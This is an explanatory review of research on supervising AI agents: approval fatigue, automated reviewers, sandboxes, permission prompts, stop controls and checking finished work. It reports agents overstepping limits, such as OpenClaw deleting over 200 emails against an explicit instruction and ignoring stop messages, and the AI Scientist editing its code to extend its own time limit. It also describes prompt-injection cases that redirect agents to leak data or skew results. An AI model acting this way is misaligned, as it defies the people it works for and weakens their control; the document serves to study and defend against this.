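Requiring approval from both the review and a tired person clicking through prompts would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the review alone, so such a person adds almost nothing as a second check.

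Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have been less careful because the codebase was artificial and a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. They also had no knowledge of the project that might have helped them spot an odd command. Developers protecting their own work could do better.

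Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes a miscount less likely, but Anthropic still chose what to compare. The commands were obviously dangerous, which favored a reviewer built to block them. But that should also have helped the people, which makes their 13.6% harder to dismiss.

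Evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the developer Simon Willison accepts that people stop paying attention to constant confirmations, but points out that the automated review still missed 11% of the commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file it will read. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks turned off. The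 models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the review, so the test could hardly show what the review added. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own results show that this will work only if they review differently from the testers. Someone who knows the system and sees two such requests a day is much more likely to catch a problem than someone answering the sixtieth prompt of a session.

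On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The August figures come only from Claude Code, so the 89% may not apply to the other apps. A command that wipes a database is dangerous in nearly any project, but the harm an email does may depend on who receives it and what the sender promised them.

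### How automated review decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version it released in spring 2026:

1. Some actions skip the review. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without it, since developers can normally see and reverse such edits.
2. For other actions, a model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If it says block, the model looks again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.
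4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product asks the person.

The reviewing model reads the person's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also lacks some context. If someone says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

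Anthropic tested the review on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The review also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though that rate is imprecise because there were so few cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the person had agreed to. For example, a developer who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

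Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, also found substantial misses.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in later versions, telling the agent that it can overwrite shared history no longer lifts the block unless the person also names the branch (the line of work to overwrite). The reviewer also enforces limits that people state in conversation, such as "don't push". But software may shorten a long conversation and drop the message that set the limit, so a firm guarantee requires a standing rule.

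### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. This example uses the catch rates from the August study and the 0.4% rate of false blocks from the spring.

| | People answer every prompt | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Harmless actions blocked | Unknown | About 400 |
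| Prompts for people to answer | 100,000 | Few |

At five seconds a prompt, people would spend 139 hours to stop one or two dangerous actions. If they caught only 5% of them, as the testers did late in their sessions, they would probably stop at most one.

The automated review does far better, but about 45 of every 46 actions it blocks are harmless. If the product sent every block to a person, that person would soon learn to click "allow", and approval fatigue would return even with fewer prompts. This is a good reason to let the agent try another route first. Most of the 400 false blocks would then delay the agent briefly instead of interrupting a person.

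The result depends on rates that Anthropic measured on different actions and different versions. With the spring miss rate of 17%, the review would let 1.7 dangerous actions through instead of 1.1. The average number of misses matters less than the damage the worst one could do, because even one dangerous action may be too many if it deletes the only copy of a customer database.

### Keeping the agent in a restricted workspace

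A restricted workspace limits that damage without depending on anyone's judgement. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with network access turned off. On a person's own computer, the operating system also limits what Codex can touch, typically to the current project. Users can choose whether Codex asks for approval before every command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the workspace, or never.

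The workspace alone can remove most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the workspace, where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but a reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three requests reached a person.

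However, a workspace has to suit the task. An agent without network access can't download a software package, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs more configuration. Some tasks also require actions outside the workspace, such as emailing the supplier. The workspace can prevent the agent from sending anything, but it provides no way to judge whether a particular email should be sent.

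An agent's permissions can vary by website. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company allows its own agents to reach expected websites, blocks others and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

The agent can still ruin files in the workspace that it is allowed to edit, and OpenAI's reviewer never checks those actions. The reviewer also refused only 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

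### When people write the rules

Standing rules might solve approval fatigue, since people can make each decision once, before they are tired. Yan tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions.

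One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the person to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
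| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving each action was statistically significant. The rules produced fewer prompts than approving each action, but the estimate of time saved was too uncertain to rely on.

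Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a later prompt, and people then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The problem is clearest with private information, where every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any required work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, and a permanent ban may have seemed rash.

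It isn't clear why this group approved so much at the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw its prompts, which left the more permissive people answering. But the group's overall blocking rate was still the lowest, even counting what the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this. Participants reported about as much control with the rules as with the other designs, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well a design protected them.

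The study supports only limited conclusions about the other designs. The reviewing model correctly passed all seven overreach actions to the person, along with three that the tasks required, so the 53.9% reflects how people responded to its warnings. If the model had blocked all ten actions itself, as Anthropic's review does, it would have prevented every overreach but also stopped the three required actions. Approving something beyond the original request also isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would be glad of the call.

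### Making "always allow" narrower

People may be more willing to approve a lasting rule when it covers less. In many products, clicking "always allow" on a file search lets the agent search every folder it can access from then on. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that offers narrower choices based on the action awaiting approval. For example, someone whose agent is looking for prices could allow later searches only in the sales folder. If the agent then tries to search the whole home folder, the system asks for permission again.

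Sixteen people tried this system and an ordinary one that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Before the trial, three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss them. With the new system's narrower choices, participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% in the ordinary system. The narrower permissions let 41.9% of the agent's actions run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the new system and one had no preference.

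The results probably differ from Yan's because participants were asked at a different time and about something more specific. Yan's participants had to decide about "deleting something" in general before they had seen any deletion, while these participants saw a particular folder and could judge it. But the trial was small, and most participants used AI agents daily. The results also don't show whether people chose suitable limits, since a person can grant access to the sales folder out of habit too.

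A product shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a rule without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who clicks "allow" ten times may be tired or running late, and may not want the same thing next week. Yan suggests having the system propose a narrow rule based on past decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the person to confirm it.

Li and colleagues also let people write absolute limits in ordinary language. The software converted 45 of 48 limits into enforceable rules. The failures included "don't touch my photos", which was too vague to convert. A product should tell the person immediately when a limit can't be converted, because someone who believes a rule is protecting their photos has no reason to watch them.

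### What a prompt should show

Some decisions will still reach a person, and for those the permission prompt has to make the harm visible. The main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is an invoice agent. A user asks it to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. While working, the agent reads hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

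Even an attentive person can't find the problem in that request, because it lies in how an earlier step created the file, and the prompt describes only the next action. The user approved the auditor, the agent may send email, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

The researchers instead propose a consequence-based prompt, which explains what an action would do given the steps before it. The top of the prompt quotes the user's limit, which allows only summary totals. Below that, the prompt shows the exact file and recipient, with the statement "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the records of the steps behind this statement. The prompt doesn't label the action as forbidden, so the user still has to compare the consequence with the limit.

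Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each person used one of four prompts. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of unsafe requests that people approved.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
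| The user's limits and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organisation alone. After adjustment, the consequence-based prompt did 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Organising the evidence probably helps, but with 20 people per prompt, the study can't rule out that it makes no difference.

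It didn't help with violations that passed through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with either prompt. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and a small diagram of how the file was produced might work better.

Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so people had good reason to keep checking. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work. The best prompt might therefore do much worse than 24.2% in daily use.

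The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the plainest one. Answering 720 prompts at 33 seconds each would take more than six and a half hours, while answering the three that reached a person in OpenAI's snapshot would take under two minutes. Detailed prompts are practical only when another part of the system has already filtered out most requests.

The statement of consequences also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that produces it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses the invoice rows, the prompt gives the person no sign of a problem. Hossain and colleagues didn't test how people respond to a wrong statement. When the software simply blocked the violations it found, along with anything it couldn't assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The researchers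 suggest letting the software block clear violations and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence.

People also need to know what their refusal will do. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. People often want the agent to look for an alternative, but "don't read my password file" is a narrower refusal than "don't do anything that needs my password", so a prompt could offer both.

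### Combining the designs

1. **Limit what the agent can reach.** Give it only the files, accounts and websites that the task needs. If it must use real data, consider giving it a copy.
2. **Enforce absolute limits with rules.** An instruction in the chat is not enough. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how a team can store its rules with a project, so that every developer starts with the same limits.
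3. **Send the remaining routine actions to automated review.** Let the agent try a safer route after a block, and keep a list of blocked actions for people to inspect. Test the review on the company's own tasks, especially if they don't involve code.
4. **Save prompts for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.** Show the person's original limits, the exact action and its consequence, with the evidence one click away. Some products keep certain decisions with people anyway. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that when Codex wants to operate another app through its screen, the request still goes to the user.
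5. **Keep lasting permissions narrow and visible.** Offer "this once" and "for this folder or recipient" before anything broader. If someone chooses "ask", show examples of the prompts they will receive. List every active permission in one place, with a button to revoke it that also applies to old sessions.

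## Watching a running agent and stopping it

Approval prompts cover only the actions that someone expected to be risky. The agent carries out the rest without asking, so an unexpected mistake may continue until a person notices and intervenes.

### What people see and what they can do about it

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agents and found three kinds of display. Some agents list their steps and open the matching screenshot when the person clicks on one. Others show the screen with the agent's activity written over it and a slider for moving back through the run. The rest only play back screenshots. Most of the nine ran a task from start to finish without asking whether the work so far was right. The agents paused only when they couldn't continue, for example because they needed a password.

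Alongside the display, a product may let the person pause the agent, take over the mouse and keyboard, redirect it by changing the instructions for the remaining steps, or stop the run. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt, take over or stop at any point. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

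An agent's stated reasons are becoming less useful for monitoring it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Stepping in before the effect occurs

Suppose the agent booking the Chicago flight ticks the box for travel insurance. To prevent the purchase, the traveller has to notice the tick, realise that nobody asked for insurance, decide that it is worth interrupting the agent, and press pause before the agent pays. A delay at any point leaves less time for the rest. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a shopping agent takes about 20 seconds per step. At that pace, a traveller who looks away for a minute misses about three steps.

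An alert helps the traveller notice a problem, and a line such as "Insurance: not in your request" helps them understand it, but neither slows the agent down. A forced wait before payment gives them time to do both and to stop the agent.

People have to guess when to pay attention if nothing prompts them to look. In an early study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. One said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

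### What the classic experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft in 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the system's failures.

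When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Someone who starts an agent and then answers email is much more like the participants with three tasks than those with one.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes handing some of the work back to the person at intervals as an empirically well-understood way to prevent complacency. In a long research task, the person could choose among the sources halfway through instead of just clicking "continue".

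Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when people have to take over from an automated system. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to recommend or make a choice, and the amount of control they kept varied. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. The researchers thought people lost track mainly because they had shifted from working out problems to passively receiving answers. Leaving people more control reduced this effect.

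A traveller who takes over the browser at the checkout page could have the same trouble. The controls work, but the traveller doesn't know which dates the agent entered or which fares it rejected. A short summary of the agent's choices so far would help more than a replay of every click.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested it on 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent. They could pause the video, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed.

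The paper says supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures support a weaker claim. People did better when supervising in ten tasks, equally well in four where everyone avoided the trap anyway, and worse in two. Some of the gains were large:

| Design | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
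| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

With about 11 people behind each percentage, one person's choice moves a figure by roughly nine points, so the smaller differences mean little.

Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping an agent for unexpected behaviour is a reasonable way to supervise it, though it would also end some harmless tasks. Operator itself may account for some of the avoided traps, since in earlier tests it had paused for confirmation on several of the hardest sites.

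People also noticed less when they supervised the agent. They reported no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's text and the live page, often missing actions as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The researchers suggest explaining the agent's choices on the page itself, for instance by highlighting what it read and which options it considered.

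The recordings paused while people thought, but a live agent may keep acting. The study is therefore better evidence of whether people object to an action than of whether they can stop it in time.

### When someone has compromised the agent

An agent's own report may mislead the person overseeing it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of candidates. In another, a tampered travel tool inflated a competitor's price. Each person did three of nine tasks and saw one of three kinds of warning.

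| Warning | Noticed something odd | Correctly described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Constant reminder beside each answer | 20.0% | Not given here |
| Alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 17.2% |

These figures are generous, because "noticed" includes people who said they were unsure, and the researchers asked only after the tasks were over. Nobody had to stop the agent. Before the study, 75.9% of participants had said they often check what AI systems produce.

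The interrupting alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the share who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel plan and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The groups for single tasks were small, but Li and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that someone interrupted while comparing itineraries still has to do the comparison. An alert should therefore open the evidence, such as the price on the airline's own site.

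Warnings also led some people who missed the manipulation to trust the product more, because they took the alerts as a sign that it was carefully made.

### How often to check

A product can schedule checkpoints, which are planned pauses where the agent shows its work and waits, so that people don't have to watch continuously. Too many checkpoints waste the person's time, but with too few, the agent may waste the rest of the run building on an early mistake.

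Zhou and colleagues noticed that people usually looked at the agent's result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. The researchers' model estimates how long each of these stages takes and chooses the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

The trade-off depends heavily on reliability. If each step has a 91% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 31% after four steps and 78% after 16. One of the researchers' simulations used a 16-step image-editing task with 10 seconds for each check, 3 seconds to inspect a past step and 10 seconds for the agent to redo one. Applying those times to evenly spaced checks gives these average totals, including the agent's working time but not the time spent explaining corrections:

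| When the person checks | Each step 91% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 356 seconds | 324 seconds |
| After every 2 steps | 286 seconds | 245 seconds |
| After every 4 steps | 266 seconds | 207 seconds |
| After every 8 steps | 284 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Only at the end | 347 seconds | 189 seconds |

Checking every four steps saves 81 seconds over waiting until the end with the less reliable agent, but a single check at the end is fastest, by a small margin, with the more reliable agent. The full model also allows uneven spacing, with more checks where errors are likely.

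Forty-eight people then tried the method with a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 264.70 seconds on average when people checked only at the end and 228.86 seconds with the model's checkpoints, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, tasks took 4.5% longer with checkpoints. All the runs compared contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller for an agent that often gets everything right. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

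The model has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It assumes that a person who checks will find the error, but people in the researchers' early study failed to identify it in 5 of 40 trials, and the manipulated agents fooled far more people. It also counts only time. Redoing a step can fix a badly cropped picture in ten seconds, but it can't recall a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. These should come immediately before the agent sends, pays or deletes, even if the time calculation would put them elsewhere.

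### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

The safety researcher in the incident Yan cites was Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenClaw had done well on her test inbox for weeks before she connected it to her real one in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent nevertheless deleted more than 200 emails.

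Yue posted screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The messages had no effect, and she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer, "like I was defusing a bomb". Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

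Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, but she had no control that worked from where she was. A message saying "stop" has the same weakness as her original instruction, and the model may not process it until a batch of actions has finished. An enforced stop works outside the model by ending the program, refusing further tool calls or withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox.

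The software block that Hossain and colleagues tested also worked outside the model. With the block on, the agent proposed unsafe actions in just as many runs as with it off, but few of those actions took effect.

The control also has to be one that the agent can't change. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its users could set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

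A stop button should therefore work on every device from which a person can give the agent work, and it should cancel actions that are waiting to run. It should then report what the agent had already done, since stopping can leave a task half finished. The person should test the button on a harmless task before relying on it. For actions that repeat quickly, a limit on how many the agent can take is even safer. If the mail software had enforced a pause after ten deletions, Yue would have lost at most ten emails before she had to act.

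### The laboratory evidence in *The Oversight Fallacy*

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

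In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, he could tell at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier. But Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

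From such cases, Passi and Singh argue that a person "in the loop" can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see the parts of its work that matter, and have real control over it. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene and neglect the rest, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the work. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. Passi and Singh want displays to pick out the few signs that reveal a failure, as the leg plot does. They also want employers to decide who may halt an agent and to give that person enough time and training, because a supervisor without these mainly serves as someone to blame.

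The team examined its agents' runs afterwards rather than live, so the fieldwork is better evidence that supervisors need expert knowledge than that they can apply it as fast as an agent works. A live display might not have helped, because the agent that substituted one fly for the group produced no error message, and its calculation would have looked tidy to a viewer without training in the method.

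Passi and Singh think people will always be necessary. They argue that better agents will fail less often but can still go wrong when turning a goal into a plan or a plan into actions. Automatic checks cover only the failures that somebody thought to specify. A biologist, for example, can object to a method that no test prohibits, and a traveller can realise that a flight that meets every stated condition lands too late for dinner with a friend.

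That is a good reason to keep people involved, but a weak reason to have them watch a running trace. The low detection rates in the study of manipulated agents make continuous watching a poor safeguard by itself. People are more likely to help if the agent stops at a few chosen points and shows them something they know how to judge. For the Chicago flight, the agent could stop at the checkout page, show the dates, airports, total price and any extras beside the original request, and wait for the traveller's answer before paying.

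## Checking finished work for errors

Some tasks have no obvious point, such as a checkout page, where the agent can stop for the person to check its work. An agent that gathers prices or writes code may finish while the person is doing something else, then return a result that looks complete. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants said they would like to leave the agent running, do other work and review the result when they came back.

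### The aquarium passes

The participants, who were already familiar with AI agents, ran three assigned tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Two were the pizza order and the tuna recipes. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits in a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

Of the 12 completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was a missing price. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find what a child's ticket cost, so it estimated. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. A wrong estimate makes the total wrong even if every later calculation is correct. With four visits, a guess that is $5 too high adds $20 to the apparent saving.

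The request also had more than one reasonable answer. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Only two participants learned of the assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found more errors.

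Magentic-UI gave participants a full trace, but nine of the 12 found its text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. Some noticed a possible problem but carried on. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". Another received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. That was sensible, since the participant knew one was missing. People who didn't notice that the ticket price was an estimate couldn't make that kind of judgment.

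### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study tried shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at tasks that the agent had already finished and judged whether each answer was right. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. Each person used three displays:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes joined by arrows show the agent's main actions in order, and clicking a box opens a screenshot.
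- **Citation.** A short passage gives the answer and how the agent reached it. Underlined phrases open the evidence.
- **Specification.** A checklist gives the requirements that the answer has to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per task |
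|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column matters most, because a person who accepts everything will score perfectly in the second. The specification did best, but its lead is uncertain. The percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, a difference of only six between the best and worst displays. Each display also had its own tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent more than two minutes longer per task with the specification.

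Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more useful than the ranking. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A reasonable process can still go wrong at a single step, as the trip to Japan did in the planning experiment. A flowchart draws attention to the overall process and away from how well the agent carried out each step.

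Because the specification left out the process, people using it struggled to see how its separate items fitted together. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant ranked the specification first for showing this, and complained that the other two displays gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

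### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked them to it. Requirements that the agent had met got a green tick, those it couldn't confirm got a yellow question mark, and those the evidence contradicted got a red cross. Clicking an item scrolled to the matching text and screenshot and highlighted the relevant words.

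Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each task.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (upper limit 0.12) |
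| Confidence out of 7 when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by how much the scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With so few people, the intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the one for time includes the possibility of no saving. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and just barely, so the false confidence is the best-supported of the three results, though its true size could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

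By the published averages, people in this small sample caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace. People who missed an error were more confident when they used the new display.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. One participant remarked that the display seemed "100% confident" whenever it showed a tick.

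People also tended to check whatever was easiest. Ten of the 12 checked arithmetic or similar details, sometimes while missing an error elsewhere in the task. No checklist could reassure them that the agent had searched widely enough, because there was nothing to click on for websites it had never visited.

Some features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which would narrow any gap between the displays. Several said they wouldn't take so much trouble in everyday life, and a quicker display might matter more to someone who has only a minute. But a real product would have to generate the checklist automatically, and it would sometimes leave out the requirement that mattered.

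Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining such a display with cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. For instance, a product could ask people to judge whether a requirement has been met before showing them the tick. A simpler change would be to reserve green for points that something other than the agent has confirmed, and to mark the rest as "reported by the agent".

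### Errors that pass the tests

Unlike the aquarium visitors, programmers can check work with tests, which are small programs that run the code on sample inputs and compare its output with the right answer. Dissanayake and colleagues studied what people do when code is wrong but passes its tests.

The 36 participants could all write at least simple Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as merging class bookings or adding up members' bills. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the required tests fail, and in the other two it had a silent error. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that every requirement was met.

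Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome. In 34 (79%) of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The booking task shows why passing tests misled people. The program had to merge classes in the same room if their times overlapped. The faulty code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one two-hour class. A test with classes at 9 to 10 and 9:30 to 10:30 gives the right result with or without this error, because those classes overlap. Only one of the 12 people given this error fixed it.

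The billing task had an easier error, which 9 of 12 people fixed. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Charging a member $50 and then refunding it would expose the error at once, because the member's total should be zero. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it, even though cancellations are part of the same task.

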